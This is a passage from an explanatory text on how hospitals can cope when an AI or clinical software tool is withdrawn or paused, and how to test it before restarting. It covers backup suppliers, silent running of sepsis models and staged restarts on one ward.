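A hospital can also lose a tool that works properly. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that on June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned 19 days later, on July 1.

In a withdrawal like this, a hospital that uses the model can only prepare a substitute in advance. It does not get to weigh the risk of keeping the module on against the risk of turning it off. Suppose a clinic uses a withdrawn model to draft replies to 300 patient messages a day, and each draft saves two minutes. The clinic would need another 10 hours of staff time a day, or 190 hours over 19 days. On the first day, it could not know how long the withdrawal would last.

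A second supplier would reduce this dependence if the hospital had already tested that supplier's model on its own tasks. It would help less if a government order covered both suppliers, or if thousands of customers moved to the same substitute at once. A hospital could also keep an open-weight model on its own computers, where a supplier could not withdraw it, but staff might have to check more of its output.

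Contracts can require notice of planned changes. Joyce and colleagues recommend that hospitals ask suppliers to disclose updates and highlight those that may affect safety. Notice gives a hospital time to prepare when a supplier retires a model on schedule, but a supplier cannot promise notice of an unexpected government order.

### Deciding when to restart

The conditions for restarting a tool depend on why it stopped. After a software fault, someone other than the person who made the repair should test it, as Wright and colleagues recommend. The tester should also check rules that nobody meant to change. The lead-screening reminder may have failed because an employee edited the wrong rule and then tested only the one they had meant to change.

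When the patients have changed but the software hasn't, the hospital has to check whether the model's predictions are accurate again. It can do this without sending nurses any warnings by hiding the alerts while the model keeps calculating scores. After Michigan paused its sepsis alerts, the model apparently kept calculating the scores that Wong and colleagues analyzed. Finlayson and colleagues recommend running a model silently in a similar way when a hospital introduces it in a new setting.

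Silent running can take weeks. A hospital with ten sepsis cases a week needs six weeks to collect 60. If the hidden model identifies 36 of them, its estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 48% to 72%. The hospital has to staff the manual checks throughout, so its plan should cover the test period as well as the repair.

The hospital also needs to check a model that returns after someone outside the hospital withdrew it, because the supplier may have changed the model or its safeguards in the meantime. The hospital can rerun a fixed set of past cases and compare the answers with those from before the withdrawal.

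Staff can then restart the tool on one ward and continue the manual checks there for a few days. If the tool and the manual checks often disagree, the hospital can turn the tool off again while the people doing the manual work are still in place.
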